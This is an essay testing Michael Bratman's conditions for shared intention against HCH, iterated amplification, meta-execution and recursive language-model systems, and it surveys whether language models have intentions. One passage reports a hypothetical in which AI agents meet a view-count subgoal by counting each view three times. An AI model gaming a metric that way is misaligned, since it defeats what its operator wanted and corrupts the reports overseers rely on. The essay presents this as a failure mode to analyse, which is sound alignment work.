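# Bratman's Conditions for Shared Intention, Tested on Trees of Copies Consulting Copies

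## Shared intention and trees of consulting copies

Philosophers of action attribute shared intention to people who do something together, such as painting a house or playing a string quartet. Intentions seem to belong to one person at a time, so it is not obvious what a shared intention could be. Michael Bratman, a philosopher at Stanford University, has worked on an answer for over three decades. On his planning theory, people share an intention when each has ordinary intentions about what they will all do and those intentions are connected in certain ways.

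HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", is an idea from research on AI alignment, the attempt to build AI systems that try to do what their operators want. In this imagined arrangement, a person answers a question with the help of copies of that person, and each copy can consult more copies. It is natural to describe all these copies as working together, and Bratman's theory of shared intention offers a way to test that description.

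### Why people make plans

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman starts with intentions for the future, such as an intention to fly home on Sunday, and asks what they do for the person who has them. He had already developed this approach in a book (Bratman 1987), which treats intentions as elements of partial plans that feed into further reasoning. Explanations of intention usually start instead with someone who is already acting. When a man raises his arm to signal for a cab, for example, his intention can seem to be just a desire to signal for a cab plus a belief that raising his arm will do it.

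Bratman gives two reasons why people form intentions for the future instead of making each decision when the time comes to act. First, there is often too little time to deliberate at that moment, and deciding in advance lets people act on careful thinking they did earlier. Second, people need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. For example, a traveller's spouse can arrange to be at the airport only if the traveller has settled on a day.

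Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, explains the rest with a plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. The plan is partial. It leaves open how he will get from the airport to her house, because nobody has the mental resources to work out every detail a month ahead, and because he will know more nearer the time. Still, the plan changes how he thinks now. He has to find a way to get to Boston, and if he never bought a ticket he would be failing by his own standards, which Bratman calls means-end incoherence. The plan also rules out considering a ticket to Paris instead, because he could not carry out both plans.

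In another of Bratman's examples, both effects shape the same decision. He intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he needs a way to get from the hotel to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he plans to meet an old friend then, so he rules it out before comparing it with the other options. He can still take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he now weighs speed and convenience against cost. He chooses between the two based on his desires and beliefs in the ordinary way, but his earlier plans had already determined his options.

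None of this would help much if people kept reopening their plans, so an intention in Bratman's sense resists reconsideration. Someone who has one will normally leave it alone unless something relevant changes, and to some extent even then. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared an intention for the future to an interim report, which people are not generally bound by once the view behind it turns out to be mistaken. Bratman thinks this comparison hides the resistance to reconsideration. For example, a woman who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert may find at the door that the tickets cost more than she expected. If she deliberated again from the start, she might pick the concert. But that would take time, and she has probably arranged other things around the theatre, so the trouble of reopening the question could easily exceed what she would gain. In that case it is reasonable for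 her to go in, even if fresh deliberation would have sent her to the concert.

People rarely calculate this. They rely on habits about when to reconsider, and Bratman judges those habits by how well they serve a person's rational desires over the long run. But nobody can rationally intend to do something they believe is impossible, so a traveller who learns that there is no way to reach Boston has to reconsider, whatever her habits.

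The theory has always been about more than human beings. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack 1988) used it to specify the reasoning component of an artificial agent whose plans serve largely to limit how much further reasoning it must do. This matters for HCH because, if intentions are states that play a certain role in an agent with limited time to think, then the way to find out whether something has them is to look for states that play that role.

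### What acting together adds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* retells a case by the philosopher John Searle. People are scattered about a park when it begins to rain, and each runs to a shelter in the middle. In a second version, the same people make the same movements as dancers in a piece set in that park. An onlooker might see no difference, but only the dancers are doing something together. Paying attention to one another is not enough to make an activity shared. Bratman notes, using an example from Margaret Gilbert, that strangers on a crowded pavement constantly adjust to each other to avoid colliding but are not walking together.

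One could say that the dancers form a group with a mind of its own and that the intention belongs to the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason for doubt. It describes a graduate student in rocket technology whose funding exists because the United States wants to win the space race. The student's work helps achieve that aim, but the student doesn't care about it and is concerned with a career and a mortgage. Someone can therefore belong to something larger and contribute to its aims without being committed to them, whereas people who act together do seem committed to what they are doing. Searle looked for this commitment inside each participant and concluded that it was a special kind of intention, a "we-intention", which no combination of ordinary intentions could replace. Bratman wants to explain shared intention without a group mind or a special kind of intention.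 He uses the planning intentions that individuals already have, except that these are about what several people do.

Bratman begins, as he did with individual intentions, by asking what a shared intention does. It coordinates the participants' actions and planning, and gives them a framework for bargaining and deliberation. The course notes *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action* illustrate this with two people who share an intention to cook dinner together. They will prepare the ingredients in an order that works, and each will bring food and tools that go with what the other brings. They may disagree about the menu, but they bargain over it taking for granted that they will cook together.

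The next step is to find a set of individual attitudes that would do these jobs in people who manage their plans rationally. Bratman takes two people who share an intention to travel together to Boston, and builds that intention out of five pieces:

1. Each intends that the two of them travel together to Boston.
2. Each intends that they do so partly by way of the other's intention that they do so.
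3. Each intends that they do so by way of detailed plans that fit together, with each of them adjusting to the other along the way.
4. Each one's intention will last, other things equal, if and only if the other's lasts.
5. All of this is largely out in the open between them.

"Travel together" has a deliberately thin meaning here, one that covers two strangers who happen to be on the same plane. If the phrase already meant sharing an intention to travel, the theory's explanation of shared intention would be circular.

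Bratman calls intentions that refer to one another in this way interlocking. This requirement excludes two travellers who each intend to get the other to Boston by throwing them into the boot of a car. Both intend that the two of them go, but neither intends this to happen through the other's own intention.

The detailed plans, or subplans, mesh when the participants could carry out all of them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, one person plans to paint the house green all over and the other plans to paint it purple all over, so they do not share an intention to paint it. Two painters who both happened to buy green paint, but would have done nothing about a clash of colours, also lack the cooperative attitude that Bratman wants to capture. He therefore requires each participant to intend that the subplans mesh.

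In what Bratman calls persistence interdependence, how long each person's intention lasts depends on how long the other's does. This dependence can have ordinary causes. For example, the trip may be no fun alone, or each traveller may need the other's help to board the plane. Bratman's openness condition, "largely out in the open", is weaker than the common knowledge his earlier versions required.

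Bratman says most of these attitudes may be implicit, so his conditions don't require much conscious thought from someone who is only going to Boston with a friend. The traveller may consciously think only that the two of them are doing this together. We can justifiably attribute the rest because the traveller is disposed to notice what the friend is trying to do, respond to it, and feel a twinge of annoyance at themselves after letting the friend down.

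### From five attitudes to coordinated action

Bratman explains why people with these attitudes would coordinate by appealing only to the pressures on individual plans, and the luggage is his example. One traveller knows that her companion cannot manage the bags alone. Her intention includes her companion taking part in the trip, so the bags are a problem of means for *her* plan, just as the unbought ticket was for the man visiting his sister. If she does nothing about them, her own plan is incoherent. She also cannot consistently arrange something for herself that would stop her companion from taking part. Since she knows that her companion's intention will last as long as hers, she has reason to expect that she will need to keep working with her companion's plans.

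A person under ordinary pressure to keep her plans coherent will help and accommodate another person once that person's participation is part of what she plans. Butterfill (2016), in *Planning for Collective Agency*, calls this interconnected planning, in which the participants' plans concern facts about one another's plans as well as facts about their surroundings and goals. The argument needs no special rule of cooperation, which is much of the theory's appeal. The theory is demanding in one respect, however, because the argument works only if each participant has an intention about what they all do. A companion who intended only to get himself to Boston would be under no such pressure to carry anyone's bags.

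The five pieces developed from a three-part formula that Bratman published in 1993, which the notes in *Bratman on Shared Intentional Action* quote. Under that formula, you and I share an intention to do a joint activity J if each of us intends that we J, each intends that we J because of both these intentions and by way of subplans that mesh, and all this is common knowledge between us. Bratman added the requirement about persistence in 1997. By the time of his 2014 book, *Shared Agency*, he had a longer list, which Tuomela sets out in a review of the book. The list requires each participant to believe that they will all J by way of their intentions if those intentions persist, and that the intentions depend on one another for their persistence. Since 1997 Bratman has claimed only that his conditions are sufficient for shared intention, not that they are necessary, so failing one of them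 doesn't show that a case lacks shared intention.

Gilbert holds that people who act together are jointly committed, and that one of them cannot simply drop out without the agreement of the rest. Bratman accepts that such obligations are common but denies that shared intention needs them. He imagines a string quartet whose members have all been reading Ayn Rand and insist that they owe each other nothing. He thinks they can still play together, and that their interlocking intentions and their skill explain how. If Gilbert is right, copies who never exchange a promise lack something essential to shared intention.

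Tuomela, who has a rival theory, objects that Bratman does not explain in detail how participants reason from the shared intention to action. Tuomela's test case is the game Hi-Lo. Two players each choose Hi or Lo, and they do best if both choose Hi and less well if both choose Lo. Hi is obviously the right choice, but a player who asks only "what is best for me to do, given what the other does?" gets no firm answer, because Lo is the best reply to Lo. Players who ask "what should *we* do?" arrive at Hi at once. Tuomela takes this as evidence that acting together involves reasoning from the group's point of view, and regrets that Bratman did not discuss such games. The objection has some force as a complaint about what the theory leaves out, but it does not show that people who meet Bratman's conditions fail to share an intention.

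There is a practical argument for using Bratman's account even in a strange case. It breaks shared intention into individuals' separate attitudes and the relations between them, so someone faced with an unfamiliar structure can look for each in turn. A theory that took "we" as basic would leave much less to check. However, the strange case may be well outside the cases Bratman had in view. In a passage that Tuomela quotes, Bratman limits the 2014 book mainly to small groups of adults whose membership stays constant and in which nobody has authority over anybody else.

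### Hugh consults Hugh

Paul Christiano came up with HCH and described it in a 2016 post, and Pace reproduces the definition in *Humans Consulting HCH*. A man called Hugh has access to a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had access to the machine. In effect, Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

For example, suppose Hugh has an hour to advise a town on whether to build a bridge. An hour is far too short, so he asks the machine what the bridge would cost and, separately, how many people would use it. The question about cost goes to a copy of Hugh, who also has an hour and knows nothing about the town's decision except what the first Hugh wrote into the question. He may divide the cost question again, asking one copy about steel and another about labour. Eventually some copies get questions small enough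 to answer without help. They send their answers back to the copies who asked, who use them to write their own, until the first Hugh has enough to advise the town.

This arrangement forms a tree, with the original question at the top and smaller questions branching off below it. Every copy starts as the same man with the same memories, and none remembers what another copy did. In the weakest version, a copy can only take a question, consult other copies and return an answer, while stronger versions let the copies interact more. HCH is a thought experiment that real systems are meant to approximate. The copies need not be human, and in the proposals that use the idea, an AI system stands in for Hugh.

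The main such proposal is iterated amplification. According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, developers would start with an AI assistant they trust and run many copies of it together, so that the group can do more than one copy could. They would then use the group to help train a stronger assistant, and repeat the process. HCH is an idealised picture of the group. The plan depends on the hope that if one copy is trying to help its operator, many copies working together will be too.

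Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI aligned with an operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. An assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges still counts as aligned if the assistant was trying to get what that person wanted. This makes alignment a matter of motive, and Christiano concedes that it is unclear how to apply concepts like intention and motive to an AI system. Applying them to a group of copies is harder still. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ* gives an example of how this could go wrong. An operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue, and one group of agents reasonably proposes increasing the number of views. Another group takes on that subgoal without understanding its purpose, and achieves it by counting every view three times. No agent wishes the operator harm, yet the operator does not get what he wanted. The FAQ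 left open the question of how to make aligned agents more capable without allowing this kind of failure.

In Bratman's vocabulary, the agents who inflated the count had a subplan but no intention about the activity it belonged to. If they had intended that everyone together raise revenue, counting views three times would have failed as a means to that end, and the ordinary pressure to keep their plans coherent would have given them a reason not to do it. This is why it matters whether the copies in a tree share an intention or merely hand work to one another. A shared intention would give a definite meaning to the claim that the copies, taken together, are trying to do something. It would not make them safe, because people can share an intention to do something terrible, such as torture, which Bratman mentions.

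Nobody appears to have published a test of HCH against Bratman's conditions, so anyone who wants a result has to derive it from the two literatures, and it could go either way. The man with a sister in Boston carries his plan from one month to the next, and two travellers can talk about the luggage, but a copy of Hugh may last only an hour and never learn what became of his answer. Bratman also wrote about small, stable groups of equals, whereas the tree can be enormous, its members come and go, and one copy sets another's task. However, the copies all begin with the same mind, including whatever Hugh intended before anyone copied him, while two travellers have to find out what the other has in mind. Which of the five building blocks can a tree of short-lived copies, with no memory of one another, supply?

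## Write down the structure to be tested

People use the name "HCH" for arrangements that differ in ways that matter to Bratman's conditions, so two people could test "HCH" against those conditions, get opposite results and both be right. In some arrangements a copy is gone as soon as it answers, while in others whoever asked can come back to the same copy with another question. *Epistemology of HCH* notes that the arrangement Christiano first defined is now called "weak HCH", because a later post extended the definition to "strong HCH". According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, most people still mean the weak version when they write "HCH", while Christiano means the strong one.

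### A trip to Boston in thirteen parts

The differences are easier to see in a tree small enough to draw. Suppose Hugh has to plan a trip to Boston for two people on $1,200. He has 15 minutes, the same limit that each worker has in Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by a research organisation that has studied how to divide up thinking. Hugh asks one copy how the two should travel, another where they should stay, and a third what they should do there. Each of these copies also has 15 minutes and asks three more:

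- The travel copy asks about flights, trains and getting around the city.
- The lodging copy asks about hotels, rented rooms and neighbourhoods.
- The programme copy asks about museums, meals and evenings out.

The nine copies at the bottom answer without help. The tree therefore has 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 copies and takes 13 × 15 = 195 minutes of work, although no copy works for longer than 15 minutes. In the usual terms for trees, the Hugh who received the request is the root, a copy that asks is a parent, the copy it asks is its child, children of the same parent are siblings, and a copy that asks no one is a leaf.

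Trees can get much bigger than this. In the comments on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH*, one reader asked what a ten-level tree could do if each copy had a day and could ask ten others. Such a tree has about 1.1 billion copies, who together do about three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could roughly get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if the copies could also pass each other pointers to information.

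The joint activity to test is the planning, so the question is whether the thirteen copies share an intention to produce a plan that costs no more than $1,200. The two travellers may well share an intention to go to Boston, as the pair in Bratman's example do, but they are not in the tree.

### Six entries on a specification sheet

Six questions settle most of what Bratman's conditions depend on:

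1. What does the snapshot contain? The snapshot is the stored state from which every copy starts, including Hugh's memories and whatever he intended at that moment.
2. How long does a copy run?
3. What does a copy see?
4. Whom can it reach?
5. Can anyone consult it again?
6. Does it know that it is a copy?

An intention has to last long enough to guide further planning, so it matters how long a copy runs and whether it can be resumed. An interlocking intention refers to other participants' intentions, so a copy that doesn't know there are others can't have one. Participants who adjust their plans to each other need a way to find out what the others are doing.

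The snapshot is the easiest entry to overlook. Suppose Hugh reads the request at nine o'clock and decides to take it on. If the snapshot dates from five to nine, all a new copy knows about the trip is what its parent writes in the question. If it dates from five past nine, every copy, including the one looking up museum tickets, remembers reading the request and starts with whatever intention Hugh had formed by then. Christiano's definition doesn't specify the time. The earlier snapshot seems the more natural reading, since the machine is supposed to be ready for any question before Hugh has one to ask. If we assume the later snapshot, all thirteen copies already have an intention about the trip before the test begins.

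### The weak tree

In the weak tree, which is Christiano's original arrangement, a copy sees only its own question and its children's answers. It can only ask its children questions and answer its parent's. So the lodging copy can't ask the root whether the travellers mind sharing a bathroom, or warn the travel copy that the cheap hotel is far from the station.

Each copy is consulted only once. If the root needs more information about the hotel, it has to start a new copy and include everything that copy needs in the question. Sibling copies also can't share what they find. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that a tree working on a mathematical conjecture might prove the same lemma thousands of times in different branches. In the Boston tree, two copies might each work out where the museums are.

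Each copy gets 15 minutes to work, but a parent also has to wait for its children. If its clock kept running while it waited, all thirteen copies would have to finish within the root's 15 minutes, and there would be little point in consulting other copies. The idealised version therefore freezes the parent while its children work. If siblings work at the same time, the Boston plan takes at most 45 minutes, 15 for each level of the tree. If they take turns, only one of the thirteen copies works at any moment, and the plan takes up to 195 minutes.

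Real people cannot be frozen, so Ought considers three substitutes. The organisers could stop the clock while the worker waits, but the worker would keep thinking and so get more than 15 minutes. They could stop the clock and have someone else finish the job from the first worker's notes. Or they could make each worker write down in advance a simple procedure for combining the answers. Ought prefers the handover, even though it loses anything the first worker had in mind but did not write down. With a handover at each of the root's three questions, four people in turn would fill its place in the Boston tree. A test of shared intention has to be about agents, and the tree's thirteen positions would no longer correspond to thirteen agents.

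The last entry on the sheet is whether a copy knows which level of the tree it is on, which one reader asked as soon as people discussed the definition. Christiano's definition gives only part of an answer. Every copy has access to the machine, so it presumably knows that it can consult further copies of Hugh. If Hugh also remembers how the machine works, each copy can reason that it may itself be one of the imitations. But all the copies start from the same memories, so a copy can learn its level only from the question it is asked.

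Another reader suggested that Hugh could pass this information along, either as a number showing how often the question has been divided or as the whole chain of questions so far. The copies do need some rule for when to stop asking and answer, because a Hugh who passes every question on unchanged produces endless copies, none of which does any work. But the number and the chain would affect the test very differently. The copy pricing hotels would learn nothing about Boston from knowing that the question had been divided twice, whereas from the full chain it would learn about the trip, the $1,200 and what its parent is trying to find out.

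### The strong tree

According to *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, copies in the strong tree can also communicate directly with each other and read and write a shared external memory. Ought credits Christiano's post on strong HCH with a somewhat different feature, follow-up messages to a copy that has already answered.

Ought separates creating a copy from sending it a message. The root first creates a lodging copy and receives a reference to it, @1. It then asks @1 where the travellers should stay, and gets back an answer and a new reference, @2, to the lodging copy as it is after that exchange. If the root sends a follow-up question to @2, it reaches a copy who remembers recommending the hotel, whereas @1 still leads to one who has not yet heard anything. Messages can contain references, so the root could send @2 to the travel copy and let it ask the lodging copy about the hotel's location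 itself.

A tree could have shared memory without follow-up messages, or the reverse. Suppose the copies want to track how much of the $1,200 they have committed. With shared memory, they could keep a running total that each copy checks and updates before it recommends anything. With references alone, a copy learns what the others have committed only if someone tells it or it has a reference to someone it can ask. So "strong tree" is still not precise enough for the sheet, and the entry for what a copy sees has to specify whether there is a memory that all the copies can change.

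Ought prefers designs in which nothing changes once it has been created, because it is then easy to say what each copy should do: "Return what is most helpful to the agent that instantiated you." If one copy could alter something that distant copies rely on, its job would be harder to state. The instruction also matters for the test, because it directs a copy to its parent's needs and doesn't mention the original request. The lodging copy could follow it perfectly while caring only about giving the root a good answer about lodging.

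Only a software worker can be returned to an earlier state. Ought points out that nobody can store a person's state and resume from it several times, so an experiment with human workers has to give each follow-up to a new person, who reads the record of the earlier exchange and tries to continue from there. The new person knows what the earlier worker wrote, but has to infer from the record what that worker was planning.

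### Meta-execution

Christiano's most precise specification is a scheme he calls meta-execution, which he also wrote as a computer program. It adds another layer to the strong tree's references. The copies are of a digital agent, A, so they can be stored and duplicated freely.

Everything in the scheme is made of messages. A message consists of text together with pointers to other messages or to agents. The Boston request might read "Plan the trip in [red] within the limit in [blue]". An agent who receives it sees those words and the two pointers, and doesn't know that the limit is $1,200 until it looks behind [blue]. This lets agents work on material that is far too long for any of them to read. At each step an agent can do one of four things:

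1. It can follow a pointer and look at another part of the material.
2. It can spawn a new agent, which gives it a pointer to that agent.
3. It can send an agent a message and see the reply.
4. It can compose a reply of its own. This ends its work and goes to the parent who started it.

A budget of operations replaces the 15-minute limit. The first agent starts with some number of operations, such as a billion, and uses one each time it looks at something or sends a message. When it sends a message that needs a reply, it must also transfer part of its budget to the recipient, who returns whatever is left over. Suppose the root has 1,000 operations and gives the lodging agent 300 of them along with a question. Sending the question uses one, so the root has 699 left. If the lodging agent uses 120 and returns 180, the root then has 879. An agent that runs out must reply at once, but it may reply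 that it needs more and explain why. An agent can tell from its budget roughly how much effort its parent thought the question deserved, which a copy with a flat 15 minutes cannot do.

Messages and agents are immutable, meaning they never change once they exist. Suppose the root asks agent A where the travellers should stay, and A recommends a hotel. A stays as it was, with no memory of the question or the answer, and the root receives a pointer to a new agent, A′, who remembers both. The root can ask either of them its next question, so if A′ formed an intention while answering, the root can still go back to an agent who never had it.

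Meta-execution adds a further layer by changing what the copies work on. In an ordinary tree, one copy of Hugh reads "Where should they stay?" and decides what to do next. In meta-execution, as Ought explains, a whole tree of copies makes that decision, with the details hidden behind pointers. Hugh's copies still do all the basic work, but they choose steps for handling the material and contribute only indirectly to answering the actual question. One copy might be asked which of [green] and [purple] is larger, open both, find two numbers and reply without learning that they were hotel prices.

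Ought mentions two advantages of this indirection. The system can reuse a step whenever it recurs, whatever the pointers refer to. And if reading some text whole would cause Hugh to malfunction, the copies may be able to analyse it piece by piece. The indirection makes meta-execution an awkward case for Bratman's conditions. Its agents can have lasting versions and reach one another, which seems to favour shared intention, but many of them may have no idea what the whole system is working on.

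### Language models that call themselves

Researchers have built language model systems similar in structure to the imaginary case of Hugh and his machine. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes one for handling texts too long for a model to read at once. The system stores the text in a programming environment and tells the model at the root only a few facts about it, such as its length and how it begins. The root writes code that cuts the text into parts and sends each part, with an instruction, to a fresh model call. The code stores the answers, and the root uses them to build its own. Each call has to finish before the next one starts.

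By default this tree has two levels. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which reproduces the experiments, explains that the calls below the root are ordinary model calls and can't make further calls in the same way. Zhang and colleagues also allowed up to three levels of calls below the root. On a task of comparing pairs of entries in a long list, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 alone, 58 with one level of calls, and 76 with three. Another model, Qwen3-Coder, gained nothing from the extra levels, and the researchers attributed its poor results with deeper trees to coding errors that spread to the calls below.

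In the GPT-5 runs, however, the calls below the root went to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, to save money. These runs have the shape of a weak tree, but the root and its children do not share a single snapshot. They are therefore not copies of one another, and an argument that starts from the copies' shared mind would not apply to them.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, describe a closer match. A single model has two operations, call and return. When the model makes a call, the system pauses the current context (the text the model is working from) and starts a new one that contains only the subquestion. When the model returns an answer, the system discards that new context and adds only the answer to the parent's. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same arrangement, in which the model reads only the context at the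 top of the stack. If such a model planned the Boston trip, at most three of the thirteen contexts would exist at once (the root's, one child's and one leaf's). The copy choosing flights would be gone before the copy choosing a hotel began.

In the basic version, the parent keeps the answer but not the text of the question it asked. Yang and colleagues describe two variants. One keeps the question in the parent's context, and the other shows the original request to every copy. They used both when they trained a small model to solve logic puzzles, so that the overall objective stayed in context for each part of the work. That model solved 95% of the medium puzzles and 64% of puzzles harder than those it had trained on, where guessing would get 50%.

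Their main mathematical result, about how much a model can compute with a limited context, holds for the basic version and both variants, so it doesn't depend on whether every copy sees the original request. That could matter a great deal for a test of shared intention, because it determines whether the copy looking up museum tickets has been told about the trip. Companies that sell AI systems use the same general approach. Zhang and colleagues, for example, count the subagents in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code among earlier systems in which a model can delegate work to itself.

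The completed sheet looks like this, with the earlier snapshot for Hugh and the basic version of the recursive model:

| | Weak tree | Strong tree | Meta-execution | Recursive model of Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Hugh before he reads the request | The same for a new copy; a later state for a follow-up | Agent A, or a later version such as A′ | The trained model, with no record of the request |
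| Running time | 15 minutes, not counting waits | 15 minutes for each message | Until it replies or its budget runs out | Until it returns an answer, within a limited context |
| What it sees | Its question and its children's answers | Also follow-ups, and shared memory if there is one | Text, pointers and whatever it opens | Its subquestion and its children's answers |
| Whom it can reach | Its parent, by answering; its children, by asking | Also any copy it has a reference to | Its parent, by replying; any agent it has a pointer to | Its parent, by answering; its children, by asking |
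| Consulted again? | No | Yes | Yes, in any stored version | No |
| Knows it is a copy? | If Hugh remembers the machine or the question mentions it | The same | If A's memory or a message includes it | If training or the prompt includes it |

Some of these entries are choices. For example, no rule gives a copy in the strong tree a fresh 15 minutes for each follow-up, but the Boston example needs a definite figure. The simplest case to test is the weak tree, where Hugh understands the machine and so knows he may be a copy. Each copy sees only the question its parent wrote, and the structure allows the three plans for travel, lodging and programme to cost more than $1,200 in total. If this tree meets one of Bratman's conditions, it does so without shared memory, follow-up questions or access to the original request. The sheet also lists what someone could change if the tree fails a condition.

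## Check whether an intention persists

Bratman builds a shared intention out of individual ones, so a tree whose copies have no intentions fails his test however the copies are connected. In his planning theory, a state has to last for a while to count as an intention. Intentions help people coordinate with their later selves, but a copy in the weak tree can do this for at most 15 minutes.

An intention might last from when a copy reads its question until it answers, or it might continue in another copy after the first one ends. These possibilities need separate tests, because a copy could plan well for 15 minutes without any of its intentions continuing in another copy.

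### Planning for a quarter of an hour

Suppose the root asks the lodging copy where the travellers should stay for three nights on no more than $450. After two minutes, the copy decides to look for somewhere near a station, but doesn't yet know whether that will be a hotel or a rented room. It fills in this partial plan by questioning its three children, then settles on a hotel at $140 a night. By minute ten it is writing its recommendation. Its early decision has done what Bratman expects of an intention, because it raised the next question and ruled out a pleasant guesthouse an hour from town before the copy compared prices.

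The copy also has to resist reopening its decision. Bratman distinguishes new information by how strongly it calls for reconsidering a plan. The copy must reconsider if it reads that the hotel is full, while reading that breakfast is free gives it another reason to carry on. The difficult cases are in between, such as when the copy notices at minute ten that one of its children mentioned a slightly cheaper room in a district it hadn't thought about.

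As with the theatre tickets, reconsidering makes sense only if the gain would be worth the effort. The lodging copy has already worked out the route from the station and written half its answer. If reconsidering would take four of its five remaining minutes and save the travellers $30, it does better to keep the hotel, even though it would have chosen the room if it had started again.

A copy can therefore have a stable intention even if its life is short. Limited time to think is one of Bratman's two reasons for having intentions, and when a copy has five minutes left, few changes of mind are worth the time they take.

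Whether a leaf needs a plan depends more on the size of its question than on how long the leaf lasts. A leaf that has to compare four museums needs a plan, but a leaf that only has to recall a ticket price can answer at once, with no plan to fill in and no time to waver. The more finely the root's descendants divide the work, the less planning the leaves have to do, so a very efficient tree might have hardly any planning agents at the bottom.

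At the other extreme, the root's 15 minutes are spread over the whole job, with long frozen waits in between. A person who falls asleep meaning to catch a train still has that intention while asleep, and the frozen root seems to keep its intention in the same way. It is the only one of the thirteen copies present both when the request arrives and when the plan is finished. In Ought's handover version, where someone else takes over after each wait, no single person holds the intention from start to finish.

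### A rule for reopening a question

Hugh's habits determine when he thinks again, but an artificial agent needs a rule. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, distinguishes reconsidering a plan, which means reopening the question, from revising it, which means changing the answer and repairing whatever depended on it. A rule for reconsidering must take less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate all the time. The rule will also make mistakes, because if it could always predict what deliberation would decide, the agent would have no need to deliberate.

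Researchers have studied such rules in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes while new holes keep appearing. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette gave one version of the agent this formula for deliberating about a hole:

likely value = score ÷ (distance from agent to hole + twice the distance from the hole to each tile it needs)

For example, suppose a hole worth 20 points is four steps away and needs one tile, which is three steps from the hole. Its likely value is 20 ÷ (4 + 6) = 2. The agent uses a much simpler check to decide whether to reconsider its choice. It subtracts its current hole's score from the new hole's score and deliberates only if the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 10, a new hole worth 25 points would not interrupt it, because the difference is only 5.

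Other experiments varied how often the agent reconsidered. Stubborn agents, which finished what they had started before reconsidering, did better when the grid changed slowly, while cautious agents, which reconsidered at every clock tick, did better when it changed very fast.

Cariani objects that comparing scores only suits tasks that have scores. Comparing how desirable two options are overall would apply to any task, but working that out is most of what deliberation consists of. He proposes that an agent compare options on single features that it already knows or can find out at almost no cost. It should reconsider when, for some feature *i*,

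*d*ᵢ(alternative) − *d*ᵢ(current plan) > *τ*ᵢ

where *d*ᵢ measures how good an option is in that respect and *τ*ᵢ is the threshold for that feature. Suppose the lodging copy's threshold for price is $40 a night. A room at $110 is $30 cheaper than the hotel, so the copy ignores it. A room at $90 is $50 cheaper, so the copy thinks again, though it may still keep the hotel because the room has no heating. In Cariani's version, the alternative must also answer a question that the agent has already settled. A good restaurant is no reason to reopen the choice of hotel.

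If the Tileworld results carry over, a copy in the weak tree can do well while rarely reconsidering its intention. The lodging copy learns something new only three times, when a child answers. In a strong tree with a running total of the $1,200, another copy's spending could make the hotel unaffordable at any moment, so a copy would have to check much more often.

### Whether a language model has intentions

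Hugh's copies can plan because Hugh can. Real systems that resemble the tree use language models instead of copies of Hugh, and philosophers disagree about whether such models have intentions.

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) consider two traditions in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. Interpretationists attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to anything whose behaviour is complex enough and best explained by them. Representationalists also require internal states that represent the world and play the right part in producing behaviour. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run programs, show much of the behaviour that interpretationists look for. They break a large objective into smaller ones, test what they have written and try something else when a plan fails. They often write out a list of steps and then follow it, which looks very much like filling in a partial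 plan.

However, Goldstein and Levinstein also see reasons for doubt. A user's prompt supplies the agent's goal, and each session starts with no memory of earlier ones. A small change in wording can also produce very different behaviour. They regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, and they conclude that the evidence doesn't settle the matter.

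The first doubt has little force here, because Hugh's copies get their goals from their parents much as employees get many of theirs from a manager, and employees still have intentions. Instability matters more, but how much depends on when it occurs. A model that would have planned differently if someone had worded the request differently may still keep to the plan it made. Dropping a plan halfway through for no reason would be much stronger evidence that it had no intention.

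Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two ways to answer the worry about instability, with opposite effects on the test. The first is to treat each session as a separate agent. For example, one session wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry, while another writes poems. This makes it easier to attribute an intention to a single model call, but it makes thirteen calls into thirteen agents with no shared past. The second is to explain all the different behaviour by one underlying goal, such as pleasing the user. Every call then starts with the same goal, much as every copy of Hugh starts with his.

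Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, looks for intentions inside the models. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*, he names five features that philosophers associate with them:

- They direct behaviour, whereas beliefs describe the world.
- They can concern the distant future as well as the next moment.
- They can be abstract, like an intention to find a well-paid job.
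- They commit the agent to one option and resist reconsideration.
- They shape further planning.

He compares these with two discoveries from research on how models work internally. Eric Todd and colleagues gave models pairs of opposites, such as "rich" and "poor", and found an internal pattern that helped the models continue the series. When the researchers inserted this pattern into a model processing only the word "common", the model produced "rare". The pattern seems to represent a task and cause the model to carry it out, as an intention might.

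Researchers at Anthropic also found that their model Claude can plan a rhyme in advance. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was active before Claude had written any of the second line. This representation made "rabbit" more likely as the final word and also influenced the words leading up to it.

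Williams thinks this is fairly good evidence of planning, but he finds the evidence of commitment much weaker. Representations of "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" were active at the same time, and all three affected what came next. The model then drew each word at random from the likely ones, so another run might have ended differently. A person can want both to have lunch with a friend and to leave town, but can't sensibly intend both if the plans conflict. Williams describes the model as biased towards an outcome without being committed to it. He concludes that these states resemble intentions in some ways but not others.

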